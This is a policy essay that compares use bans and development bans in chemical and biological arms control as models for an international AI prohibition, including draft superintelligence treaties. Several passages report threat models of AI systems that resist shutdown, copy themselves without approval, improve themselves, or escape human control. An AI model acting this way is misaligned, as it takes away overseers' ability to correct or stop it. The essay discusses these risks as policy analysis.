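# Use bans and development bans in chemical and biological arms control as models for prohibiting AI

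## What the 1925, 1972 and 1993 treaties forbid

International law against chemical and biological weapons rests mainly on three treaties. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids states to use such weapons in war. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 (CWC) forbid states to develop, produce or keep them. People who want an international prohibition on some kinds of artificial intelligence use these treaties as models but disagree about what lessons to draw. Some would first ban harmful uses, as the 1925 protocol did. Others would ban dangerous systems before anyone builds them, and a third group doubts that either kind of treaty suits AI. Much of the disagreement depends on exactly what the three treaties cover.

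Chemical weapons poison their victims, as chlorine and mustard gas did in the First World War. Biological weapons cause disease with a living agent, such as the anthrax bacterium, that multiplies inside the victim. Toxins, which are poisons that living things make, do not multiply, but the BWC covers them too.

### From the Hague to Geneva

The Hague Declaration of 1899 banned the use of asphyxiating gases in war before any army had used them on a large scale. Both sides in the First World War used gas anyway, and it caused more than 100,000 deaths and over a million casualties, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a summary and analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 repeated the ban on use and forbade Germany, alone among the signatories, to possess, manufacture or import chemical weapons. The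 Washington treaty of 1922, on submarines and noxious gases, would have restated the ban on use among the main naval powers, but it never came into force because France refused to ratify it over the submarine clauses.

The first ban on possessing chemical weapons is older than the Geneva Protocol, but the victors of a war imposed it on the loser without accepting it themselves. A general ban had little support. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025), a history written for the Protocol's centenary, reports that in 1920 the military advisers of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, held that limits on making gas in peacetime would not restrict its use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. The French delegate René Viviani thought that preventing the use of gas required preventing its manufacture, and that this would be harder than for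 guns and ammunition. Many of the chemicals also had ordinary commercial uses.

The 1925 Geneva Protocol came out of a conference on the international arms trade. The United States proposed a ban on exporting gas for use in war. France suggested a protocol against using gas, and Poland had the text extended to cover germ warfare. The final text does not mention exports or other transfers.

The 1925 Geneva Protocol is barely a page long and sets out its prohibitions in one sentence. The parties "accept this prohibition" on gas, so far as they have not already joined a treaty against it. They also "agree to extend this prohibition to the use of bacteriological methods of warfare" and "to be bound as between themselves". The sentence therefore binds the parties to a rule against gas that earlier treaties had already declared, and adds a new rule against germ weapons. Both rules cover only use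 in war, so a party could make these weapons, stockpile them and sell them to friendly states without breaching the Protocol.

### The three texts, act by act

Four of the BWC's fifteen articles matter here. In Article I each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful ...". This general-purpose criterion distinguishes a weapon from a vaccine laboratory's stock by the holder's purpose in keeping it. Article I applies the same ban to equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. Article II requires parties to destroy any of these agents, toxins or equipment they hold, or to divert them to peaceful purposes. Article III forbids parties to transfer them to anyone, or to help other states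 or international organisations make or acquire them. Under Article VIII, nothing in the BWC reduces a state's obligations under the Geneva Protocol.

The CWC's core obligations are in Article I, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces as *Article I General Obligations*. Each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons, to "engage in any military preparations" to use them, or to help anyone do what the treaty forbids. Each party must also destroy its chemical weapons, any it abandoned on another party's territory, and its chemical weapons factories.

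| | Geneva Protocol | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed or opened for signature | 17 June 1925 | 10 April 1972 | 13 January 1993 |
| In force | 8 February 1928 | 26 March 1975 | 29 April 1997 |
| States parties | 146 | 189 | 193 |
| Use | Forbidden in war, between parties | Not named in Article I; parties read it in | Forbidden by name |
| Military preparations for use | Not covered | Not named | Forbidden |
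| Development | Not covered | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Production | Not covered | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Stockpiling and retention | Not covered | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Transfer | Not covered | Forbidden (Article III) | Forbidden |
| Existing weapons | Not covered | Destroy, or divert to peaceful purposes (Article II) | Destroy |
| Weapons factories | Not covered | No separate duty; Article II covers "equipment" | Destroy |

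The Geneva column shows a use ban, which forbids certain uses of a thing but not making or keeping it. The two columns on the right show development and possession bans, which forbid developing, producing, acquiring or keeping a thing even if no one ever uses it.

One treaty can contain both a development ban and a use ban. The CWC targets the weapons themselves, but the last paragraph of Article I is a plain use ban, under which parties undertake not to use riot control agents "as a method of warfare". That paragraph addresses a decades-long dispute over whether the Protocol's phrase "other gases" covered tear gas. In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, for a resolution declaring the use in war of any chemical or biological agent contrary to international law. The United States, which was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, voted no and denied that the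 Assembly could properly interpret treaties by resolution.

The clauses on helping others also differ, in a way the table doesn't show. The CWC forbids assistance to "anyone". The BWC forbids transfer to any recipient, but its clause on assistance mentions only states, groups of states and international organisations, not private groups. The BWC's parties have since declared that Article III covers recipients below the level of the state, and the UN Security Council obliged every state, in a 2004 resolution, to withhold support from non-state actors seeking such weapons.

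Nearly all states have joined the two conventions, but fewer have joined the Protocol. Zanders counts 146 parties to the Protocol on 1 April 2025. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, the treaty page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, lists 189 parties to the BWC and four states that have signed but not ratified it. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, lists 193 parties to the CWC. The OPCW (2025), which inspects and reports under the CWC, confirmed in its September 2025 report that Israel had signed but not ratified the treaty, and that Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had done neither.

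### "As between themselves" and "never under any circumstances"

The words "to be bound as between themselves" make the Protocol a contract, as Zanders describes it. Each party gives its pledge only to the other parties, and the pledge depends on their keeping theirs. Suppose that states A and B have joined and state C has not. A may use gas against C without breaking the Protocol. If B uses gas against A, the contract between them lapses and A may use gas in return. The Protocol also does not protect colonies and insurgents, because they could not be parties.

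Many governments explicitly reserved a right to retaliate when they joined the 1925 Protocol, declaring that they would stop observing it towards an enemy who broke it or whose allies did. In practice, the Protocol worked as an agreement not to be the first to use chemical or biological weapons. NTI attributes this mainly to the reservations, whereas Zanders finds the right to retaliate in the Protocol's own wording and treats the reservations as underlining it. The difference could matter for a state such as Germany, which entered no reservation.

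The conventions drop the condition. The words "never in any circumstances" in the BWC, and the nearly identical phrase in the CWC, bind each party separately, whatever an enemy does and whether or not that enemy has joined. A party attacked with nerve gas still must not reply with it, or even own any. In an introductory note on the BWC for the United Nations, the jurist Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov (2021) points out that the words "hostile purposes" and "armed conflict" extend that treaty beyond wars between states to civil wars and even disturbances that fall short of armed conflict.

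Most governments and legal scholars now hold that the 1925 Geneva Protocol's ban on using chemical and biological weapons has become customary international law, which arises from long and general practice and binds all states, including those that never joined the Protocol. NTI is more cautious and is confident of this status only for the ban on first use.

### How the BWC came to cover use

Article I of the BWC does not list use among the acts it forbids. Some of the states that negotiated the treaty thought this was a flaw. Others thought the new treaty did not need to repeat the ban, because it complemented the Geneva Protocol, which already prohibited use.

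The Protocol's ban was conditional, which is a problem for that second answer. Article VIII of the BWC preserves whatever each state had undertaken under the Protocol, and many had undertaken only not to use the weapons first. As late as 2021, Tuzmukhamedov counted 38 BWC members that had not joined the Protocol. For those states, any treaty ban on use would have to come from the BWC itself.

At the BWC's Fourth Review Conference in 1996, Iran proposed amending the treaty's title and Article I to mention use explicitly. The chairman's summary, BWC Review Conference's *Agenda Item 10 Articles I-II*, records that no delegation supported germ warfare, but that they disagreed considerably about drafting. One delegation, citing the negotiating record, argued that the omission of use might be connected with the retaliation reservations and so cast real doubt on whether the BWC banned use. Several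 others wanted the text made explicit and noted that the treaty provides for its own amendment. Opponents warned that opening one article to amendment would open the rest. They also feared a two-tier regime, in which any state that failed to ratify the amendment would appear to condone the use of biological weapons.

The conference chose interpretation, and its Final Declaration, in the BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996), affirmed that hostile use by a party, "in any way and under any circumstances", is "effectively a violation of Article I". Use is "effectively" a violation because a state that uses a weapon must first have developed, made, acquired or kept it, and Article I forbids all of these. Even a state that turned a lawful vaccine stock into a weapon would, from that moment, be retaining the agent for a purpose the treaty does not allow. The preamble also supports this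 reading, since it states the aim of excluding the use of biological agents as weapons. The same declaration described retaliation reservations as "totally incompatible" with the BWC, which follows from the same reasoning, since a state cannot lawfully retaliate with a weapon it may never hold.

The conference left Iran's proposed amendment with the governments that keep the treaty's records, which were to circulate it and act on it if a majority of parties asked. Article I of the BWC still does not mention use. Later review conferences repeated the 1996 reading, and UNODA says the BWC "effectively prohibits" use. This reading seems legally solid enough because the parties have affirmed it so consistently, but it remains an inference they drew from the text. The CWC explicitly bans use in its Article I.

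A ban on possessing a weapon also rules out using it, but a ban on use alone still allows possession.

### The same distinction for AI

Suppose an AI model, a trained system such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, is good enough at finding software flaws to shut down an electricity supply. Governments could prohibit using a model to attack a power grid, which would be a use ban. They could also prohibit building a model able to do so, which would be a capability ban. A capability ban is a rule against creating or holding systems able to do a stated thing, and is the AI counterpart of a development and possession ban.

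Under a use ban, a company may train a model that can attack a power grid, keep it and sell access to it. The grid's owner may run the model against its own control software to find weak points. Nobody breaks the rule until somebody attacks, and the authorities must then trace the attack to its source. Under a capability ban, the company breaks the rule by training the model, even if no attack has occurred. The authorities must establish through tests and measurements what the model could do, and the grid's owner loses a useful tool unless the rule makes an exception.

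The verbs in the two conventions apply to AI fairly easily. Developing and producing a model would mean training it. Retaining it would mean keeping a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and are stored as a computer file. Transferring it would include giving that file to another company or publishing it for anyone to download, and destroying it would mean deleting every copy. The Protocol's condition also applies. If states promised only "as between themselves" not to attack power grids with AI, a signatory could still use its model to attack the grid of a country that had not signed.

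The BWC is less like a capability ban in what it forbids. It forbids agents only when they have no peaceful justification, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, in a quantity that suits the work. A capability ban, as defined here, applies to whatever a system is able to do, so it would cover a system able to attack power grids even if its makers never intended that.

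## The case for banning uses first

People who want to ban harmful uses of AI first can point to the conference that produced the Geneva Protocol. Its delegates set out to stop the trade in gas, concluded that they couldn't, and within six weeks had signed a ban on its use instead.

### How the export ban failed in 1925

The conference met under the League of Nations from 4 May to 17 June 1925 to finish a treaty on the arms trade. The draft covered only conventional weapons. On 7 May Theodore Burton, the congressman who led the US delegation, proposed adding an absolute ban on exporting gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". As Zanders recounts, Burton himself raised two difficulties before reading out the text. Somebody would have to distinguish gases for war from gases for industry. The ban would also treat countries unequally, because those that made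 gas could keep supplying themselves while the rest could no longer buy it.

The conference never overcame either difficulty. Its technical committee of military, naval and air experts drew on chemists whom the League had consulted. *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (Zanders, 2015) quotes the committee's rapporteur, the Italian general Alberto de Marinis, who reported that every material needed for gas warfare was in everyday industrial use. André Mayer of the Collège de France saw very little difference between manufacturing medicines and manufacturing poisons for war. Joaquin Zanetti of Columbia University warned that a chemical factory could switch to war production "almost overnight". The French delegate Colonel Réquin thought states might at best ban the export of certain gas-filled shells, but never the chemicals. Arms controllers now call such materials dual-use, meaning they have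 both peaceful and hostile uses.

States without a chemical industry also saw a trade ban as a threat to their security. The Turkish delegate argued that a country with a developed industry would always have the advantage in a gas war, so its rivals would need to import what they could not make. The committee's report of 27 May, quoted in Zanders's longer history of the conference, concluded that a trade ban "would in no wise stop producing States" from using gas. Soviet Russia's neighbours were worried because it had stayed away and no promise made in Geneva would bind it.

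The conference also faced a legal obstacle. The draft treaty let governments license exports only of arms whose use international law did not prohibit, so the conference's lawyers had to decide whether the law already prohibited the use of gas. They could not agree. The Washington treaty of 1922 was not in force, and Hungary argued that the Treaty of Versailles bound all its signatories, but others disagreed. Japan's ambassador pointed out that a ban on exporting gas would imply that using it was already illegal.

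The technical committee wanted to leave the matter to a special conference. On 5 June the Swiss delegate asked for something more definite, and Burton replied that more than forty states were already present and could agree on a text at once, using the words of the Washington treaty. Most speakers supported him. On 10 June the delegates approved the Protocol, which had no clause on trade, and they signed it a week later.

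### Zanders's thesis

For three decades, Jean Pascal Zanders, a historian of chemical and biological disarmament, has drawn the same general conclusion from these debates. In his 2015 account, he writes that the negotiators came to understand that without a global ban on use, "no other weapon-related activities could legally be curtailed". *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a later post on his website, The Trench, repeats the point.

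The argument for banning uses first is that a use ban gives states a standard for judging shipments and stockpiles. The chlorine in a gas shell is the same as the chlorine in a waterworks, so a rule on exports, stocks or factories has to separate legal from illegal chlorine by the purpose for which it is held. But a government can hardly outlaw preparing for gas warfare while gas warfare itself remains lawful. *The CWC in the Context of the 1925 Geneva Debates* (Zanders, 1996) describes the CWC as working this way. Its parties have outlawed gas warfare and all preparation for it, so they no longer need to decide how threatening a chemical is in itself.

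Zanders finds the same pattern in the debate over gas masks. Hungary wanted to exempt protective equipment from the export ban and to publish every discovery about defence against gas. France objected that rules on defence would concede that gas warfare might happen, and Hungary withdrew the idea. The CWC, by contrast, lets parties equip themselves with protection and ask for help if they are attacked or threatened with gas. Nobody reads those clauses as accepting gas warfare, because the same treaty forbids it.

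The Treaty of Versailles also offers some support for banning uses first. Even its clause forbidding Germany to manufacture gas began by stating that the use of gas was prohibited. The textbook *A Guide to International Disarmament Law* likewise says that bans on use "firmly underpin" any duty to disarm.

The record of 1925, however, seems to show only that a trade ban without a use ban was unworkable. It does not show that a use ban must come first, in a treaty of its own, since states could forbid use and possession together, and some later treaties followed a different order. The delegates recognised that only a global ban on making gas would remove the threat for everyone, but Zanders notes that they had no mandate to negotiate disarmament. The use ban therefore also reflected what they were able to agree on.

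Some of the technical objections may also have reflected unwillingness. In his 1996 article, Zanders says it is unclear from the proceedings whether France's objections concealed other motives. France had reportedly delivered a plant for filling gas munitions to Spanish Morocco in 1921, and several European governments thought that helping smaller states arm with gas served their own security, because they saw the danger as one side having a near monopoly.

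### The same argument about AI

The case for banning AI uses first starts from the claim that harm lies in what people do. Matt Perault, who works on AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes this argument about US domestic law in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). He observes that the law punishes a murderer whatever the weapon. Someone who injures another person with a hammer is liable, yet no legislature has written a special code for making hammers. He argues that in most cases existing law already prohibits the harm, whether or not the offender used AI. His firm invests in AI start-ups and would gain from the policy he recommends, which is a reason to check the argument but doesn't refute it.

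The same AI model can be used for good and bad ends, as chlorine can. An article in Fortune (2026) argues against relying on tests before release, because a regulator certifying an AI system as safe would have to foresee every context it might work in and every tool it might use, including tools not yet invented. The article proposes regulating AI as governments regulate driving or medicine, with continuous evaluation of what systems do in practice. In one respect the problem is worse than it was in 1925, because the makers of a general-purpose model may not know everything it can do. The League's chemists knew what mustard gas did to people, and their only difficulty was that its ingredients had other uses.

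Small AI developers fear that a rule on building models would entrench the largest companies, much as states without a chemical industry feared in 1925 that a rule on trade would entrench the chemical powers. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued in 2024 that if the law made developers liable for general-purpose models, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could build them (quoted in Willison 2024). He wanted rules for high-risk applications such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Perault makes much the same point about start-ups.

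Rules on use are not necessarily lighter, though. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), in a paper co-written by the policy analyst Dean Ball, argues that they can burden the industry as much as rules on models do, and often more. Compliance costs fall first on a model's users, but users who face high costs adopt less AI, which hurts developers. The paper also argues that a single model is a poor target for regulation, because powerful AI systems now often combine several models with other software.

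Advocates can add that harmful uses leave evidence for the authorities to investigate. Perault would fund training for prosecutors and coordination between agencies, so that they can build cases against people who misuse AI. The Geneva Protocol is a precedent for investigating states. It gave the UN Secretary-General a legal basis for investigating alleged chemical attacks in the Iran-Iraq war, which led to a standing procedure. According to Zanders, a UN mission under that procedure confirmed in August 2013 that the ban had been broken in Syria, and two months later Syria joined the CWC under pressure from Russia and the United States.

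This point applies only partly to AI. A gas attack leaves victims, contaminated soil and pieces of the munition. A cyberattack run by an AI model may leave only computer logs, which the attacker can erase or forge, and investigators may not be able to tell from them which model was used or who gave the orders. Perault's comparison with murder also assumes that police and courts have power over the suspect, but a government that breaks an international use ban usually faces only other governments.

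The last step in the argument is political. States will give up a practice more readily than a technology, because doing so doesn't restrict their industries and laboratories. The best evidence for this is the six-week conference in Geneva. American state politics offers weaker evidence. *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, found that roughly three-quarters of the state AI bills it examined dealt with downstream uses rather than the design or development of models. This evidence is weaker because bills are only proposals and state legislatures don't have to worry that a foreign rival will cheat.

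Perault and Howard want rules on use instead of rules on development, whereas Zanders's history supports starting with rules on use and adding rules on development later. Anyone who uses the hammer comparison to argue for a first treaty on use therefore also accepts a reason never to negotiate one on development.

### Use rules that already exist

The most developed example is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans practices that the EU considers unacceptable, including manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people, and social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It also bans inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and building facial recognition databases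 by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act is mostly broader than a use ban, though it looks like one because it describes practices. For most of these practices, it separately forbids placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service, and using it. A company that sells a social scoring system in the EU breaks the law even if the buyer never uses it. Only the rule on live facial recognition by police in public places is limited to use, and it has exceptions, such as searching for a missing person.

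The EU AI Act does not ban developing or possessing AI systems. It generally does not apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market, so a company may build a social scoring system and keep it in its laboratory. It also exempts systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the systems that matter most to an arms control treaty.

Article 5 therefore combines a use ban with a ban on supply. The US delegation in Geneva proposed the same combination late in May 1925, in a revised text that would have bound states to renounce the use of gas and prohibit its import and export. The delegates kept the use ban but dropped the trade ban. The EU can keep both partly because it has a common market to police and authorities that can fine sellers.

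An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material to the list from 2 December 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A general image model may be able to produce such material and also do a great deal of lawful work, which is the situation advocates of use bans have in mind.

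The great powers have agreed on much less. On 16 November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers one use of AI and leaves both countries free to develop any military AI, including systems that advise on nuclear war. It is a political declaration with no means of verification. It shows that the two rivals could agree to limit a use while competing over the technology, though the limit required little change from them because neither government had announced plans to hand that decision to a machine.

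A coalition of more than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations wants to go further. In September 2025 it launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to reach an international political agreement by the end of 2026. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, sets out what such an agreement might contain, including bans on using AI for mass surveillance, impersonating people, lethal autonomous weapons and running critical infrastructure without human oversight.

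### The means stay ready

A use ban lets states keep the means of breaking it. Zanders, who argues for banning use first, acknowledges this. He wrote in 1996 that the Geneva Protocol even strengthened the grounds for arming with gas, because a state could present its arsenal as legitimate defence against a violator. In 2015 he added that the share of independent states with an offensive chemical weapons programme was never higher than on the eve of the Second World War, fourteen years after the Protocol was signed. Whether the Protocol helped prevent the use of those arsenals during the war is a separate dispute.

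A similar build-up could happen with AI. States that had promised not to attack each other's power grids could go on training models to do it, and each could say that it needed them for deterrence or to test its own defences. A state that decided to break the promise could also do so quickly. A gas attack needs filled shells, aircraft and trained troops, while a state with a suitable model may need little more than access to the target.

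In reply, Zanders argues in his 2025 history that the Protocol gradually pushed chemical weapons to the margins of military doctrine. Governments that had announced they would not use them first found it increasingly hard to justify the cost of offensive programmes, and this helped make disarmament possible. The mechanism is plausible, since armies compete for money and a weapon they may not use first is an obvious place to cut. But he leaves the detailed evidence about national decisions to a future study, and the effect was slow at best. The BWC came 47 years after the Protocol and the CWC 68 years after it. Disarmament on that timescale would offer little reassurance to anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

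The reply is weakest where a single violation would be irreversible. The OECD post on red lines argues that liability, fines and even criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to a permanent loss of human control over AI. An AI system might also cross a line without any user asking it to, such as by copying itself without approval, and there would then be no obvious culprit under a rule that applies to users. The post therefore adds prohibitions on what AI systems themselves may do, such as giving usable help with biological weapons. Developers would have to prove before release that their systems will not do these things, even when a user tries to trick them. The post concedes that the developers of many current language models probably could not prove this. Any system that failed this test would be kept off the market before anyone had misused it, so the rule goes well beyond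 a use ban.

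## The case for banning development and possession

Some advocates of AI prohibitions think a ban on use would come too late. They want governments to forbid building certain systems, above all superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Such a system might cause harm without being instructed to, and people might not get a second chance to stop it.

### The 2025 statement and a draft treaty

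In October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed the call, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, stresses the political range of the signatories. They included Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

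In one respect, the signatories of the 2025 statement asked for less than the BWC's parties accepted. The BWC's parties agreed "never in any circumstances" to develop or possess biological weapons, whereas the signatories described a moratorium that could end under certain conditions. One condition was a scientific consensus, but the signatories did not say who would decide that scientists had reached one.

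Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley turned the demand into a draft treaty in November 2025. They also published it in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI. Under Article I of the draft, each party "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence, and must prevent anyone within its jurisdiction from doing so. The article also forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, because nobody knows how much further progress would produce it. Other articles spell out this rule by limiting computing power, chips and research. The halt might last for decades, but companies could keep running existing AI systems and build new ones for particular applications, such as driving or medical diagnosis.

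Unlike the BWC, the draft makes no exception for peaceful purposes in Article I, its core rule, so a company that built superintelligence to cure cancer would still violate it. One reason is that Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence by accident. The drafters of the CWC had no similar worry, because a chemical company does not acquire a nerve gas arsenal by accident.

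Enforcement would extend to countries that never joined. As a last resort, parties could sabotage or bomb data centres wherever someone was trying to build superintelligence. Neither the BWC nor the CWC authorises attacks on non-members. Scher and colleagues defend the clause by arguing that one superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the 2025 statement, wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home first and then gather a coalition. He argues for this in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a guest commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. Miotti proposes the same sequence for the United States. Scher and colleagues put much less weight on national bans. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company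 caught up, so the agreement they propose starts with both countries. A British ban would presumably delay superintelligence even less, and its value would lie mostly in persuading other countries.

### What these advocates take from the BWC and CWC

Scher and colleagues take their draft's core rule from nuclear law, modeling the preamble and first article on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Under the NPT, the nuclear powers promise not to give nuclear weapons to other states or help them make any. Scher and colleagues go further in their draft because India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the NPT, and they think a ban on superintelligence must not fail even once.

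The NPT also dealt with a weapon that already existed. Scher and colleagues' main precedent for banning the development of a dangerous technology in advance is the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which forbids states to use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, or to transfer them to anyone. The passage they quote bans use and transfer, but it does not stop a state from developing and keeping such lasers. They concede that this wording does not cover testing or accidental creation.

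From the CWC they take procedures:

- The CWC requires states to declare their chemical weapons factories and open them to inspectors. States have declared 97, and have destroyed most of them under verification. The draft would require similar declarations for large clusters of AI chips.
- Any CWC party can request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site in another party's territory. The draft copies the idea but requires the United States and China both to approve each visit.
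- The CWC gives a party ten days to answer another's query about its compliance. The draft allows five.
- A state must give 90 days' notice before leaving the CWC. The draft requires 12 months, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

Scher and colleagues also cite the CWC's ban on transferring weapons as a precedent for controls on chip exports. They cite the BWC only for its review conferences, which take place every five years. The draft would require them every three. They think these precedents show that governments can adopt such clauses, but not whether the clauses would work for AI.

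An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was closer to the CWC. It appeared on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would have created an international agency with a conference of the parties, an executive council and a technical secretariat, as the OPCW has. The council would have had 15 members and taken most decisions by majority vote. In the November 2025 version, the council has only two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto.

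Another page on the book's website, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, cites the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties together as precedents for verifying compliance. The BWC is a poor precedent for this because it has no inspectors. Browne and Miotti mention neither convention and compare AI only with nuclear weapons. None of these advocates uses the BWC or CWC to argue that a ban should cover development. The parallel between their proposals and those treaties' core obligations comes from comparing the texts.

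### The argument step by step

The advocates spread their reasoning over several works, and none of them sets it out in full. It can be reconstructed as four premises:

1. A use ban works by deterring a user.
2. A system that acts on its own has no user to deter.
3. The first failure may be irreversible.
4. A capability, once built, will be used in a crisis.

The conclusion is that the rule must bind before the system exists.

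The premise about deterrence applies to misuse as well as loss of control. A use ban can only influence people who can weigh the consequences of breaking it. Fear of retaliation may keep a general from using gas, and fear of prison may keep a criminal from attacking a power grid.

The premise that there may be no user applies only to loss of control, and Browne and Miotti rely on it most. Browne calls a nuclear weapon an instrument rather than an agent because it cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. He expects superintelligence to be able to do all three. Miotti adds that the whole system of international security assumes that humans control the most dangerous weapons. A sceptic could answer that somebody must have trained the system and switched it on, and that the law could punish that person. But the threat of punishment would have to deter people from building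 or launching the system, which would make the rule one on development or deployment. The threat would also do little to deter developers who sincerely expected to stay in control.

Irreversibility, too, matters mainly for loss of control, by Scher and colleagues' own account. They list cyberattacks, new biological weapons, mass surveillance and wars among the dangers of AI as a tool, and say humanity could probably survive these. They see a greater and more irreversible danger in systems able to disempower humanity permanently. Deaths from a pandemic engineered with AI would be irreversible, but governments would survive and could tighten the rules.

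The likelihood of an irreversible failure remains a matter of expert judgement. Browne recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, found it extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. By contrast, he says, today's leading AI scientists report that no technical means of controlling superintelligence is in sight. The comparison makes the current warnings look somewhat better founded than they are, because the scientists of 1945 had a specific physical reaction to calculate and nobody has an equivalent for AI. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. That share is alarming, though most respondents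 gave a lower figure.

The premise about crises is primarily about misuse, since it concerns people's decisions to use what they have. Scher and colleagues, Browne and Miotti do not argue for it in this form. Both sides used gas in the First World War despite the Hague Declaration, which supports the premise, but in the Second World War armies held large stocks of gas and mostly did not use them in battle. This history supports little more than the claim that such weapons "may be used" in a crisis. Scher and colleagues do argue that some AI capabilities could undermine deterrence and reward whoever strikes first. A state with such a capability would have more reason to use it in a crisis than the armies of 1939 had to use gas. A crisis matters less directly for loss of control, but it could push a government into switching on a system that it would otherwise have tested for longer.

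Scher and colleagues also give practical reasons for acting before training, which do not depend on what happens in a crisis. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors must police everything people do with it as well as any new training, which is harder and more intrusive. Delay also gives chips time to spread and governments time to build secret facilities. Miotti fears that within a few years superintelligence could require so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible. These reasons apply to misuse as well as loss of control and, unlike the other premises, require no speculation about motives.

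For some kinds of misuse, however, it is already too late for a preventive ban. Miotti reports that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. A ban on such systems would now have to make their owners give them up, as the CWC did with existing chemical weapons. Halting AI development before superintelligence is also a very broad way to prevent misuse. Scher and colleagues say that people who do not fear a loss of control could still support a halt because it would reduce misuse, mass unemployment and geopolitical instability. But someone worried only about attacks on power grids could ask for a much narrower rule.

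### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The coalition behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines sought an agreement by the end of 2026 with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Its fears include both misuse, such as engineered pandemics and mass disinformation, and the loss of human oversight over powerful autonomous systems (Fast Company South Africa, 2025). According to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*, the letter does not call for specific red lines, so readers have to infer what the signatories want to ban from examples given elsewhere.

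Most of the examples given in coverage of the call for AI red lines are use bans. A news summary, *Global Call for Binding AI Red Lines by 2026*, mentions giving AI direct control of nuclear arsenals, lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Verge added AI that impersonates a human being. Under a use ban, a company could lawfully build and keep a model able to run a surveillance network or pass for a person, provided nobody used it that way. For lethal autonomous weapons, states could agree either not to use them or not to make them.

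The Verge's other example, a ban on AI that replicates itself, comes closest to a development ban, because in practice the people who build the system would have to comply with it.

By late November 2026 governments had not reached the agreement the coalition wanted. The most advanced talks on any of its examples, those on autonomous weapons, ended in Geneva on 21 November without binding rules. States agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had pressed for binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia objected, and the talks required unanimity, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

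Three days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to set up AI safeguards within a year, Euronews reported in *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His deadline falls almost a year after the coalition's. In the United States, AI companies had signed a "morally binding" accord in September to police themselves, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026), but the coalition had asked for an agreement between governments.

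### Objections and replies

A ban on development would prevent benefits as well as harms. Scher and colleagues accept this, and say that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technology. But they argue that people would keep today's AI systems and could still develop specialised ones for medicine or transport, and that no government would tolerate a 10 per cent risk of extinction from any other source. Their case is strong for anyone who puts the risk near that level. For someone who puts it at one in ten thousand, decades without more capable general-purpose AI could lead to more deaths than the ban would be expected to prevent.

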